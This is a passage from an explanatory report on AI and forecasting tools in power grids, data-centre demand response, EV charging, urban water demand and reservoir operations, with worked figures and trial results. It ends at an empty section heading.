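The field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, used 256 chips in an Oracle data centre. On 1 and 3 May 2025, when demand peaked at two local utilities, the chips had to use 25% less power than usual for three hours. Conductor had to lower the power over 15 minutes and later restore it over another 15, then keep it below the earlier level so that the delayed work did not cause a new peak. It met these terms both times, and met its targets in all 33 of the trial's experiments. These included 212 jobs, none of which slowed by more than its label allowed.

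The researchers, most of them from Emerald AI, had measured every job beforehand, which a busy data centre can't always do. A second trial ran without that advantage for five days in London in December 2025. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, sent requests to 96 chips that drew 130 kW. Jobs started and finished at random, Conductor had no schedule of them, and some requests came without warning.

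Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) reports these results:

| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Cut 30% at once, modelled on a lightning strike in 2019 | Done within 40 seconds |
| Cut 40% at once | Done in about a minute |
| Cut 10% for ten hours | Held throughout, with the most urgent jobs at 98.8% of normal performance |
| Offset the surge in demand after a televised football match | Power fell as the simulated demand rose |
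| Follow the carbon emissions of British power every five minutes | Followed |

The trial had 22 events with more than 200 separate power targets, and the chips met every target. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* refers to more than 200 "grid events", which makes the trial sound larger than it was.

The jobs the partners list are training, fine-tuning and batch work, so the London trial is weak evidence for how a data centre full of chatbot traffic would respond. The trial was also tiny. A 30% cut by the London chips saves 39 kW, while Britain lost 1,380 MW within seconds in 2019. Making up that loss with 30% cuts would have taken data centres with a combined load of 4,600 MW. The partners compare the 40-second response to that of industrial batteries, but large batteries can respond in about a second. When Britain lost the Norwegian cable, frequency fell within two seconds.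 A data centre with this software could help the grid recover from such a loss, but something faster would have to stop the initial fall.

Emerald AI has tried sending work that can't be delayed to another data centre. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report that software sent 10% of the live queries at a site in Virginia to one in Illinois when the Virginia utility was near its winter peak. This relieves the power lines into Virginia but does less for PJM, whose grid includes both Virginia and northern Illinois, because the Illinois site then uses more power.

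The next planned site, Aurora in Virginia, would draw nearly 100 MW, more than 700 times as much as the London chips. Its cooling equipment will also have to follow the changes in load, which neither trial tested.

### Setting limits in place of approving actions

Nobody could approve these actions one at a time. If software revises the plans of 100,000 cars every half-hour between 23:30 and 05:30, it makes 1.2 million decisions a night. A person who spent five seconds on each decision would need about 1,670 hours to check one night's work.

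People make fewer, broader decisions. A grid operator decides how much to cut demand, when to start and for how long. A driver sets the time the car must be ready, and a data centre's customer accepts a limit on how much a job may slow down. Sunrun's staff decide whom to enrol and can stop the whole programme, and its contract lets battery owners leave. Inside Climate News' *Virtual Power Plants Showed Up for Their Biggest Test Yet* reports that each battery keeps enough charge for a power cut later that day.

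The main argument for this arrangement is that each action is small and easy to undo. If the software misjudges one car, the driver sets off with a half-full battery and may use the override next time. Cutting off a whole neighbourhood is a much larger action and harder to undo, and PJM leaves that decision to people. Staff who supervise a virtual power plant can watch totals, such as the number of overrides and how much of the requested response was delivered. A sudden rise in overrides would suggest a problem even before anyone had examined individual cars.

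Large numbers also make the total predictable, as long as devices fail independently. Suppose 10,000 chargers each have a 90% chance of obeying a command. On average 9,000 will obey, and the typical deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30 chargers

If there is also a 1% chance that the company's server fails and no charger responds, each charger's reliability barely changes, from 90% to 89.1%, but the typical deviation in the number that respond rises 30-fold, to about 900. Adding more devices reduces the error from individual failures as a share of the total, but not the error from a server failure.

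### When thousands of devices move together

A fault or an attack could also switch devices on or off at the wrong time. If a bad update or an attacker started 200,000 chargers of 7 kW at once, demand would jump by 1,400 MW, equal to the supply Britain lost with the Norwegian cable. NESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* warns that the software and communication links behind such devices will become "a major new operational risk".

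Britain's main safeguard is a random delay of up to ten minutes, which each charger applies before it starts, stops or changes the rate of charging. Spread over ten minutes, the 1,400 MW arrives at about 140 MW a minute, which gives other plants time to respond. Chargers must also be able to delay by up to 30 minutes, which would slow the rise to about 47 MW a minute. Pod Energy, a charger maker, says the delay also staggers restarts when power returns after an outage or when many chargers lose their connection. A charger must still be able to charge a car after losing its connection, so a server failure does not leave drivers stranded.

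Owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while a charger is providing the fastest grid services, because a delay would make those useless. Its maximum length can also be changed over the internet, so an attacker with access to that function might shorten it. Even when the delay applies, the full 1,400 MW still arrives within ten minutes. The British government plans to apply its cyber security rules to companies that control 300 MW or more of household devices, according to its *Large load controllers*. About 43,000 chargers running at once would reach 300 MW.

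Devices can switch on at the same time even when all the software works as intended. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) used charging data from 96 British homes with cheap night rates to simulate local networks of 120 and 205 households. Once 30% of homes had an electric car, charging at around 01:00 created a peak as high as the usual evening one. With more cars, the night peak reached 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak. Delaying the start of charging by ten minutes hardly helps, because each car charges for hours.

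Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a field experiment in Alberta, Canada. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, they call the new peaks "shadow peaks". They assigned real cars to hypothetical transformers, ten to each, and rewarded some owners for charging off-peak. According to *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), a review of such studies, overloads more than doubled under the rewards, while managing the charging centrally halved them.

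That review also argues that simulations exaggerate the peaks home batteries cause when prices change in real time. If thousands of batteries charge in the cheapest hour, their demand raises the price, and some should move to another hour. Most simulations leave this out. The argument is reasonable for a market price, but it doesn't apply to a night rate fixed in advance, and a national price won't necessarily rise when one street's transformer is overloaded.

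Billing each household for its own peak demand does not fully solve the problem either. *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (2026), a Swedish simulation, found that this kind of tariff avoided about 90% of the transformer upgrades that would be needed if cars followed only the market price. But each household lowered its own peak while still charging at the same time as its neighbours. In networks of 21 to 150 customers, the share of customers with an overloaded transformer was about 15 times as high as with charging recorded in real homes.

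Central management works better against shadow peaks because one program can give neighbouring cars different hours. But a fault in that program is also more dangerous because it controls more cars. Samende and colleagues propose that the local network company give each charging company a band of capacity based on past demand and current conditions. It would pay the charging company to stay between 40% and 70% of its allocation, and could withhold money if it went over 100%. This gives the charging company a reason to spread out the charging, but it would not stop a faulty program, because the company would lose the payment only after the overload. Stopping a faulty program would require a limit in the charger or at the transformer, where it would still apply when the central software was wrong.

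## Adelaide and London, Ontario: predicting how much water a city will use

SA Water, which supplies more than 1.8 million people in South Australia, forecasts Adelaide's water use for each of the next seven days and uses these forecasts to plan the output of its treatment plants. London, Ontario, has built a model that forecasts water use four years ahead, mainly to estimate the city's income from water bills. The British utility Thames Water has led a trial of forecasts made weeks ahead. People use all three kinds of forecast to make plans.

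### What a forecasting error does to stored water

An invented city shows why the daily forecast matters. Its tanks hold 40 million litres at midnight, and operators must not let them fall below 15 million, which they keep for fires and burst mains. The treatment plant supplies 100 million litres a day, and forecast demand is 110 million. The sum is

storage at the end = storage at the start + supply − demand

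so the day should end with 40 + 100 − 110 = 30 million litres. If customers actually use 130 million, it ends with 10 million, which is below the limit. To finish at 15 million, the plant would have had to supply 15 + 130 − 40 = 105 million litres.

The forecast was 20 million litres too low, yet 5 million more from the plant would have been enough, because the tanks had 15 million to spare. But the correction gets harder the longer operators take to notice. If customers draw water at a steady rate, the figures are:

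| When operators notice | Water in the tanks (million litres) | Rate the plant must then run at (million litres a day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight | 40 | 105 |
| Noon | 25 | 110 |
| 18:00 | 17.5 | 120 |
| 20:00 | 15 | 130 |

If the plant cannot run faster than 110 million litres a day, noon is the last chance.

Real jumps in demand can be larger than this one. Coliban Water, a utility in the Australian state of Victoria, reported that a heatwave in January 2026 raised its customers' daily use from 51 to 84 million litres within a week. Its crews worked around the clock to run the treatment plants faster.

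### From Adelaide's weather to six treatment plants

SA Water invested in a desalination plant and a link between the north and south of Adelaide's network in 2010. Operators could then move water to almost any part of the city, which gave them many more ways to meet demand, but they needed to know where that demand would be. Stantec, an engineering company, finished the first set of tools to help with this in 2014. Its *Using machine learning to better understand consumer needs* describes a later upgrade of the forecasting tool, which cost A$960,000 and can produce a forecast in 20 seconds.

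The upgrade replaced a regression formula with models that staff train in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. *Enhancements and validation of a demand forecast tool for SA Water* (2018), by Duncker of Stantec, describes three steps.

Each day, when the national weather bureau issues its forecast, the tool first predicts total demand over the next seven days for Adelaide and, separately, for Myponga, an area to the south with many holiday homes. It uses past demand, rainfall, maximum temperature, the calendar, population and an index of soil moisture. The index matters because people water their gardens less on a hot day if it rained heavily a few days earlier.

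Next, the tool divides each total among 130 supply areas, using seasonal billing records for different kinds of customer and estimates of how much of their water they use outdoors. Fifty major customers, some with unusual patterns of use, have their own categories.

For the last step, operators enter how they plan to run the network over the next seven days, including which boundaries between areas will be closed and which transfers they will make. Their entries determine where each area's water comes from. The volume for a plant is then

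volume = Σ (share of the area's water that comes from the plant × the area's demand)

added up over all the areas. Suppose an area needs 12 million litres on Thursday and normally gets 70% from plant A and 30% from plant B. It adds 8.4 million litres to A's total and 3.6 million to B's. If the operators plan to close the boundary on B's side that day, all 12 million go to A. The tool repeats this for six treatment plants.

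Only the first step uses machine learning. If an operator forgets to enter a closed boundary, the volumes for two plants can be wrong even when the forecast for Adelaide is exactly right.

### How SA Water checked the forecast

SA Water required its developers to keep some past data out of the training and use it to check the model. The Adelaide model reached a coefficient of determination, or R², of close to 0.95. The measure compares the model's squared errors with those of a forecast that always gives the average:

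R² = 1 − Σ (actual − forecast)² / Σ (actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means the model's predictions match actual use perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. Because a city's water use varies so much between winter and summer, a model with an R² of 0.95 can still make large errors. If daily demand typically differs from its yearly average by 150 million litres, an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of √0.05 × 150, or about 34 million litres.

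The errors in daily use were about that size. Duncker reports that forecasts for Adelaide were off by 7% on average in the summer months of December 2017 and January 2018, or about 40 million litres a day against average demand of 564 million. A 7% error would be very poor for a next-day forecast of electricity demand, but a water utility has tanks and several hours in which to react. Duncker writes that the new version is more accurate, but does not compare it with the older model over the same days. The Myponga model was only "satisfactory", partly because of poor measurements at a large storage tank.

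Every day the tool also calculates a hindcast, which is the model's output for a past day using the actual weather. Suppose the forecast was 500 million litres, the hindcast is 540 million and customers used 560 million. The weather forecast then accounts for 40 million litres of the error and the demand model for 20 million. Staff can also see the average error over the past 30 days for each region and treatment plant, so they should notice if the model is slowly getting worse.

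### What SA Water uses now

SA Water's control centre still uses demand forecasts, but it is unclear whether they come from the 2018 model. The centre has a live hydraulic model, which uses current measurements to simulate pressures and flows in the pipes. Inside Water's *How AI and digital twins in water utilities are converging for impact* lists demand forecasts among the hydraulic model's more than 3,000 live data feeds. Operators can use the model to simulate changes to the network every two hours.

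In *SA Water is advancing their digital maturity with live water network modelling* (Barazandeh, 2026), SA Water engineer Oras Abbas explains that staff can copy the live network and test a change on the copy. In dry conditions, they used the model to find places where people without mains water could fill up without straining the pumps. Abbas says operators came to trust the model mainly by using it during real outages, when they could see how closely it matched the network. Abbas also reports fewer supply interruptions but gives no figure, and the page was published by Autodesk, which makes the software.

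The evidence on the forecasting model conflicts. The contractor Synechron describes a daily forecast for SA Water that runs on Azure Machine Learning and that staff have learned to retrain on their own. This may be the 2018 model or a successor. But iTnews, reporting on a later tender in *SA Water to modernise its data stack*, said the utility used its Azure account only to store sensor data. SA Water also planned to retire overlapping data tools once it had a new platform.

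A newer machine learning tool has replaced the spreadsheets SA Water used for long-term planning, such as deciding when to build new infrastructure, according to the Australian Water Association's *Next generation forecast modelling for effective decision making*. In the same article, Duncker mentions the short-term tool as an earlier, separate project.

### London, Ontario: four models and one budget

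London's city government needs to know roughly how much water it will sell over its four-year budget. Its Municipal Artificial Intelligence Applications Lab led the work on a forecast, according to the city's code repository, *Water Demand Forecasting*. *Univariate Long-term Municipal Water Demand Forecasting* (VanBerlo, Ross and Hsia, 2021) describes how the team chose a model. Ross and Hsia worked for the city, and VanBerlo was a consultant.

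The team had water bills, which cover about a month each and start on different days for different customers. To get a figure for the whole city on day d, it spread each bill evenly and added up the results:

city use on day d = Σ (customer's use in the billing period / days in the period)

A family that filled a swimming pool on one hot Saturday therefore appears to have used a little more water every day that month. This averaging does little harm to a budget forecast, but it removes the peaks that an operator has to prepare for. It also means that London's error scores can't be compared with Adelaide's.

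VanBerlo and colleagues compared linear regression, the city's existing method, with two neural networks and Prophet, a forecasting method that researchers at Facebook developed. The convolutional network uses sliding filters, as one of Hydro-Québec's models does, and the recurrent network processes the days in order, carrying information forward from each to the next. The team trained each model on earlier data and tested it on the period that followed, then repeated this for several periods.

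| Model | Average percentage error | Standard deviation between test periods (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 5.22% | 3.30 |
| Convolutional network | 4.02% | 2.13 |
| Recurrent network | 3.87% | 2.30 |
| Prophet | 3.83% | 1.22 |

Prophet had the lowest average error, but its lead over the recurrent network was only 0.04 percentage points, which is far too small to be meaningful with so few test periods. On a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the recurrent network was slightly ahead. Prophet's errors varied less from one period to the next, which is useful for budgeting.

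The team had two other reasons to choose Prophet. The city had lost the bills for seven months of 2014 and about two months of 2017, and the people who would use the forecast didn't want the gaps filled with estimates. Neural networks handle gaps poorly, so the comparison used only data from June 2017 to September 2020, although Prophet could learn from all the available data since July 2009.

The other reason was that staff can see how Prophet arrives at a forecast. In outline, it is a sum:

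forecast = trend + seasonal effects + holiday effects

The trend is a series of straight lines. The seasonal part is a sum of smooth waves that repeats every year, and a second sum repeats every week. On a hypothetical July day, the trend might be 112 million litres, with the season adding 14 million and a holiday adding 0.1 million, for a total of 126.1 million. If a councillor asks why the July forecast is so high, staff can point to the 14 million litres added by the season. VanBerlo and colleagues argue that a city government should be able to justify its forecasts to anyone who asks.

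In London's model, the seasonal swing is at least 20% of the trend. No holiday changes the forecast by more than 150,000 litres, or about 0.1% of a typical day's use. The team suspects that holidays and weekdays matter more than the model shows, because spreading billed water use evenly across days hides their effects.

VanBerlo and colleagues report an error of 2.51% in their summary. This figure comes from a second test, which covered only Prophet, trained on the longer records. The drop from 3.83% to 2.51% therefore reflects more data and different test periods, and does not show how much more accurate Prophet is than a neural network.

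The test periods were about 200 days long in the comparison and about a year long in the second test, both shorter than the four-year budget. An error in the trend grows over a longer period. If real demand grows one percentage point a year faster than the model predicts, the forecast will be about 4% too low by the end of the budget, even if its seasonal pattern is perfect. The team sensibly kept the slope of the trend fixed after the first 80% of the training data, so that unusual demand during the 2020 pandemic would not distort the four-year forecast.

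VanBerlo and colleagues planned to retrain the model as new bills arrived, and the city released the code so that other municipalities could use it. It is unclear whether London still uses the forecast. A four-year forecast made from the 2020 data would have ended in 2024. The city could now compare that forecast with customers' actual use, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

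### Leaks, restrictions and changed habits

All these models learn from past use, and the records can mislead them in several ways.

Leaks can distort demand forecasts. Utilities often estimate demand from meters on the pipes that lead into a district, and those meters also count water that escapes underground. Suppose 10 million litres a day flow into a district and 2 million of them leak. If repairs save 1.5 million litres, a model trained on the old records will keep forecasting 10 million when the district now needs 8.5 million. A new leak pushes inflow above the forecast, which is a useful warning, but if the utility retrains the model on those days, the model will learn to treat the leak as demand and the warning will disappear.

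SA Water had a similar problem with its hourly curves, which divide a day's forecast over 24 hours. Its older curves for homes came partly from meters in the network and so included some leakage, although the tool already had a separate category for losses. Researchers at the University of Adelaide had collected smart-meter data from 120 homes over three years. Between midnight and 06:00, the standard curve could put home use at more than twice the level in these data. It was up to 50% too low at 07:00 and 25% too low at 20:00, and its morning peak began an hour late. A forecast with such a curve can be right for the whole day and still leave a tank short of water in the morning. When the project team tried the new curves in the hydraulic model, the modelled flows into one large, mostly residential zone matched the meter readings better.

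Restrictions on garden watering distort the records in a different way. During a ban, a hot day adds little to demand because people are not allowed to use their sprinklers. A model trained on those years will underestimate the effect of heat once the ban ends. SA Water's first forecasting tool used restrictions as an input, according to Technical Review Middle East's *South Australia Water Saves US$2.35mn in energy costs with Bentley software*. That helps only if the records contain enough days both with and without a ban.

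Habits and populations also change. SA Water's *Summer water use sizzles as Adelaide records highest level in 20 years* (2026) reports that the city used 58.2 billion litres in the summer of 2025–26, the most since 2003–04. Water use in the last two summers was about 21% above the average of the previous ten. A forecast that repeated that average would have been about 17% too low.

A model with temperature, soil moisture and population among its inputs should predict part of such a rise, since SA Water attributes it to the climate and a growing population. But the model would still have to handle conditions that are rare or missing in its training data. On 27 January 2026, after Adelaide's warmest night on record (34.2 °C), SA Water's customers had used 1.31 billion litres in 24 hours. SA Water's yearly sales forecast was also too low, which its *2024-28 Performance Report* attributes to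 low rainfall, high temperatures and dry soil in 2024–25.

SA Water no longer relies on a single forecast when planning decades ahead. Its new long-term platform calculates a range of demand under different assumptions about climate, population and customer behaviour (Duncker, 2026, in *Sustainable water management*).

### Does a more accurate forecast improve operation?

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes what somebody does. In the invented city, a forecast that is 7% too low leaves about 22 million litres in the tanks at the end of the day, and one that is 4% too low leaves about 26 million. Both are well above the limit of 15 million, so operators would probably do the same thing. Accuracy matters on the day when demand reaches 130 million litres.

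In *Evaluating the Value of Water Demand Forecasts for Real-Time Operation*, Hao, Cominola and colleagues criticise research on water demand forecasting for judging forecasts almost entirely by their accuracy. Most research on controlling pumps, meanwhile, assumes that future demand is known perfectly or equals a past average. To connect the two, Hao and colleagues trained several kinds of model on ten years of data from a Dutch network to forecast demand between one hour and 14 days ahead. They then gave the best forecasts to software that controls a simulation of the network, with eight pumps, a valve and five tanks.

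The software uses a method called model predictive control. It looks for the pumping plan that solves

minimise Σ (electricity price × energy used by the pumps), while meeting demand and keeping each tank above its safe level

In the usual form of this method, the software carries out only the first part of the plan, then takes new measurements and plans again, correcting forecast errors along the way. Two forecasts with different average errors might lead to the same pumping cost, and this framework can show whether they do. Hao and colleagues' abstract describes the framework but doesn't report savings.

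Two forecast errors of the same size can differ greatly in cost. Suppose pumping a million litres takes 400 kWh, and electricity costs $0.10 per kWh at night and $0.30 during the day. If the forecast is 10 million litres too low, the utility has to pump that much in the daytime, which costs an extra 10 × 400 × $0.20 = $800. If the forecast is 10 million litres too high, the utility pumps too much at night but can mostly use the water the next day. A utility with plenty of storage might therefore save money with a less accurate forecast that is usually a little too high, provided the water doesn't stay in the tanks so long that the disinfectant weakens.

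Competitions make forecasts easier to compare because every team works on the same data. *Battle of Water Demand Forecasting* (Alvisi, Franchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 31 teams forecast demand in metered districts of a real network. The organisers concluded that integrated approaches to forecasting are important and that a method should be judged on more than one measure, district and period. A model that wins in a district of houses in spring may do badly in a district of offices in August. The contest did not test what operators would have done with the forecasts.

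Alvisi and colleagues also note that utilities generally prefer a method they can interpret over a more complex one that predicts about equally well, because the interpretable method is easier to use in decisions. London's choice of Prophet is consistent with this preference.

Utilities that have measured savings usually credit them to a whole system, so it is hard to tell how much came from the forecast. An article in Technical Review Middle East that promotes the software puts the savings from SA Water's early tools at US$2.35 million. SA Water had switched from fixed electricity prices to market prices, and the tools helped it schedule pumping for when power was cheap. The savings depended on price forecasts and pump schedules as well as water demand, and some might have been possible with a simple estimate of the next day's water use.

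The largest operational gain may come from automating the response. In Western Australia, the utility Water Corporation uses software to set the pumps on a 560-kilometre pipeline built in 1903. Every 30 minutes, the software analyses recent trends, calculates a pumping plan and changes the settings without waiting for approval. Inside Water reports that it cut energy costs and alarms, and paid for itself in three years, two years sooner than expected.

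### Thames Water: forecasts for the next six weeks

Weather forecasts are useful for about 10 to 14 days, but some decisions at a water utility need more notice. If Thames Water wants to empty a tunnel for inspection or shut down part of a treatment plant, it has to book contractors weeks ahead, and a hot spell during the work could leave customers short of water. From 2023 to 2025 it led a project with Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, on forecasts up to six weeks ahead. *The Use of Sub-Seasonal Forecasting to Improve Operational Decision Making* (Pocze, 2025) reports the results. Eight water companies, including Thames Water, took part in a year-long trial of the demand forecasts.

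The demand model is a statistical one, known as a generalised additive model. Like Hydro-Québec's older models, it adds up separate effects, but it learns the shape of each curve from the data:

demand = f₁(day of the year) + f₂(day of the week) + f₃(maximum temperature) + f₄(rainfall) + …

The developers trained the model on a random 80% of the past days and tested it on the rest. Picking the test days at random makes the test easier, as it did with Britain's reserve prototype.

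Forecasters can't predict the temperature on a particular day five weeks ahead, but they have some skill at predicting the broad arrangement of high and low pressure, which the Met Office sorts into 30 patterns. The developers used the demand model to estimate what demand would have been on each day since 1960, then grouped those days by weather pattern. That gives a range of demand for each pattern, and the forecast combines these ranges.

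A hypothetical week in July has three possible patterns. "High demand" here means a level that demand exceeds on 10% of days at that time of year.

| Weather pattern | Forecast chance of the pattern | Chance of high demand if it occurs | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet and westerly | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Changeable | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Hot and still | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 13% |

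In the forecast, the chance of high demand is 13%, compared with the usual 10%. Staff receive a probabilistic forecast like this twice a week, with a red, amber or green marker showing the level of risk.

With this information, Thames Water's staff draw up a six-week production plan for London, England. They use it to decide when to take equipment out of service, and can move a start date before contractors arrive on site. They can also schedule short maintenance jobs in seasons they used to avoid. Other companies used the forecasts to decide when to deploy standby generators or bring in extra staff. One suggested asking customers to save water before a hot, dry weekend.

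The forecasts could not show how much water a plant should produce on a given day or whether an outage was safe. Pocze explains that users have to combine the forecast with what they know about current demand, the plants' capacity and other outages. A 13% chance of high demand may be acceptable when every plant is running but not when one is already shut. One company found the forecasts less accurate for a single catchment than for larger areas. A parallel trial tried to predict alarms at sewage works and pumping stations, but rainfall was only weakly related to the number of alarms, and one company in the trial reported "very few tangible benefits".

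Thames Water estimated that the demand forecasts saved £910,000 in its London region over one financial year, and expected the saving to reach £1.5 million a year. Pocze does not explain how Thames Water calculated this, and another company in the trial had no data on measurable impact. But the service should cost about £10,000 to £15,000 a year, so it would pay for itself even if only 2% of the estimated saving were real.

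It is harder to judge whether the forecasts are right, because a single outcome can't show whether a 13% chance of high demand was accurate. Staff would need many such forecasts to check whether high demand follows about 13% of the time. Several companies wanted more of these checks, and one said it understood the forecasts better after comparing them with what happened. A year also contains few extremes. One company in an area short of water had no long period of high demand during the trial, so it has not yet seen how the forecasts perform when it needs them most.

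## Reservoirs in the western United States: forecasting inflow and deciding releases

Many large reservoirs have to use the same space to catch floods, supply cities and farms through dry summers, and generate power. Catching a flood requires empty space, but a full reservoir holds more water for the summer and generates more power from each cubic metre, because the water falls further to the turbines. Every decision about the water level therefore favours one purpose over another.

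Release decisions can be hard at Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in the Russian River basin of Northern California. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, trace both floods and droughts there to atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that cross the Pacific. A few of these storms bring much of the year's rain, and in some winters hardly any arrive, so an operator who releases water in December does not know whether storms in February will replace it.

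### A storage limit set by the calendar

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs many federal dams, completed the dam at Lake Mendocino in 1959. The dam's operating manual contained a guide curve, which gives the most water that operators may keep in the reservoir on each date.

American dam operators measure water in acre-feet, each about 1,233 cubic metres. Lake Mendocino holds 116,500 acre-feet when the water reaches the spillway, the channel that carries away any excess. From November to the end of February, the guide curve allows only 68,400 acre-feet, which leaves 48,100 free to hold floodwater. The limit rises from 1 March to 111,000 acre-feet on 10 May, then falls again in October.

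When a storm pushes storage above the curve, operators have to release the excess as quickly as they safely can, even if the next two weeks look dry. They try to keep the flow downstream at the town of Hopland below 8,000 cubic feet (227 cubic metres) a second.

This was sensible when the curve was drawn up. US dam building peaked in the 1960s, when forecasters could not reliably predict rainfall, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) at the University of California San Diego. Engineers therefore based the rules on past weather and left a generous margin. A calendar rule is also easy to check, and bad forecasts cannot affect it. But like NESO's old reserve tables, it takes little account of the weather on a particular day.

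The rule's drawback became clear after December 2012, when storms brought water that the guide curve required operators to release. Very little rain followed, and storage fell steeply over the next two years. The lake was already short of water because a hydropower project had cut its diversions from the neighbouring Eel River by 56% since 2006.

### Letting forecasts adjust the limit

In 2014 the Corps, the local utility Sonoma Water, CW3E and several other agencies began working on forecast-informed reservoir operations, or FIRO. Under FIRO, operators may keep some water above the guide curve while the forecast is dry, but must release it before a large storm arrives.

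The version they tested has a buffer of up to 11,650 acre-feet above the winter limit. Each day, software runs a 15-day probabilistic forecast made of many possible inflow sequences, and calculates what each would do to the lake. In outline, it looks for the smallest release that satisfies

share of sequences in which storage exceeds a critical level ≤ tolerated risk

for every day ahead. Suppose there are 61 sequences and the tolerated risk for day five is 10%, so at most six may exceed the critical level. If 12 do, the operators have to release enough water to bring six of them down to it. They rank the 12 by how far they overshoot, and the seventh on the list sets the amount. If that sequence is 3,000 acre-feet too high, they need to release 3,000 acre-feet before day five.

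The buffer must be small enough for operators to empty within the period that forecasters can predict. At 2,000 cubic feet a second, operators release about 4,000 acre-feet a day and can empty the buffer in about three days. Jasperse and colleagues identify forecasts one to five days ahead as the most important.

The software recommends a release but cannot carry it out. On the project's website, Corps staff can choose the release required by the old manual, the one based on forecast risk, or one they enter themselves. A second program then checks the choice against the dam's physical and legal limits and shows the effects downstream. Only the Corps' San Francisco office can select a schedule and send it to the river forecasters.

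### Two winters of trials and a new manual

The first full trial took place in the wet winter of 2018–19. Operators held extra water for much of the season and drew the lake down before storms in January and February. In mid-March the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than it would have under the old rules. Operators then released so much water that the gain was gone by early April. Jasperse and colleagues think smaller releases could have saved a good part of it.

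In late February of that winter, forecasts failed to predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the Russian River, and the river flooded. The operators managed the lake safely, but with less warning than usual. Afterward, the Corps was reluctant to allow an earlier spring refill the following year, although simulations had shown that this would save the most water.

The winter of 2019–20 was the third driest in 127 years. It had only three atmospheric rivers, all before mid-December, and no rain in February. Operators kept the water from the early storms, and by the end of winter the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more than the old rules would have allowed. About 5,000 acre-feet of this was diverted from the Eel River in February. According to Sonoma Water, the water saved that month probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021.

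These gains are easier to believe than most of the savings claimed for forecasting tools, because anyone can measure the level of a lake and the old rule was fixed, which leaves little doubt about what would have happened under it. There is more doubt about what would have happened without NESO's solar forecast or managed car charging.

Two winters are a small sample, so Jasperse and colleagues also simulated four plans using forecasts for 1985 to 2017. Most of these forecasts were recreated with a later weather model.

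| Plan | Forecast it uses | Median storage on 10 May, compared with the old rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guide curve | 15-day, probabilistic | 27% more |
| Buffer above the curve, early spring refill | 15-day, probabilistic | 20% more |
| Adjustable curve | Five-day, single figure | 18% more |
| Buffer above the curve, as tested | 15-day, probabilistic | 15% more |

None of the plans increased flood damage. The project's committee preferred the second plan, with an estimated benefit of $9.4 million a year, to the first, with $9.9 million. Most of the benefit could therefore be achieved without giving up the guide curve, and the plan with the simplest forecast came close to the preferred one.

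In October 2025 the US Army Corps of Engineers signed a revised manual for Lake Mendocino that lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in the flood space when they judge it safe. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) calls this the first change to the dam's flood schedule in 66 years. The manual relies on five-day streamflow forecasts from the National Weather Service, and operators "retain full operational control and authority", according to the Corps's *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025).

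CW3E estimates the total gain at Lake Mendocino between 2017 and March 2026 at about 54,500 acre-feet (67 million cubic metres), a little under half the lake's capacity. In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet after a fairly dry winter. A Sonoma Water engineer told The Ukiah Daily Journal (*Less rain, more storage*, 2026) that it would have held less than 68,000 acre-feet without FIRO.

*Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (Maven's Notebook, 2026) reports a larger, statewide estimate from a study published that August. But results from Lake Mendocino may not apply in other regions. Winter rain on the West Coast comes from large weather systems that forecasters can track across the Pacific, and Jasperse and colleagues note that rainfall forecasts are generally less accurate elsewhere in the country.

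### Physical models, forecasters and a little machine learning

Machine learning had very little to do with the results at Lake Mendocino. The inflow forecasts came from a federal river forecast centre, which makes them in three steps:

1. **Weather models.** Global models calculate from the laws of physics how air and moisture will move.
2. **A forecaster.** A person picks the model that best suits the situation and adjusts its rainfall using local knowledge. Such adjustments have historically improved rainfall forecasts by 10% to 30%.
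3. **A river model.** Another physical model calculates how much of the rain will reach the lake, and a hydrologist may correct the result.

For the 15-day forecast, statistical software turns the weather forecast into many possible versions, and the river model runs once for each.

Machine learning first had a peripheral role, correcting weather forecasts. Researchers trained a convolutional neural network to correct a global model's forecasts of water vapour over the Pacific. It reduced errors by about 5% at the start of the forecast and by more than 20% seven days ahead. CW3E began running it live only in the later part of the 2020 water year, which ended that September, and published the output on its website. More recently, CW3E has reported on a neural network that corrects forecasts of the height at which snow turns to rain in the Sierra Nevada. That height affects how soon water reaches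 reservoirs, because rain runs off at once while snow stays on the mountain.

The physical forecasts were good enough for the purpose, though far from perfect. For daily inflow, R² (the measure SA Water used for its demand model) fell from 0.84 one day ahead to 0.53 five days ahead. At five days, weather models typically misplaced the landfall of an atmospheric river by about 500 km, and the Russian River basin is only about 160 km long. Forecasts also tended to underestimate the largest inflows. Jasperse and colleagues estimate that a five-day inflow forecast in January 2008 was about 9,700 acre-feet too low, based on the worst rainfall error in their records for large storms. An error of that size would have used up about a quarter of the 36,450 acre-feet of flood space left in the lake when the buffer was full.

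FIRO saves water mostly by relying on forecasts of dry weather. Forecasters correctly predicted 97% of the days with less than an inch of rain, though predicting "dry" every day would have scored 100% on this measure. It is more reassuring that, when Jasperse and colleagues examined 100 days of extreme rain, they found that a global weather model had given a good indication of them up to five days ahead.

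### The Bureau of Reclamation tries a learned river model

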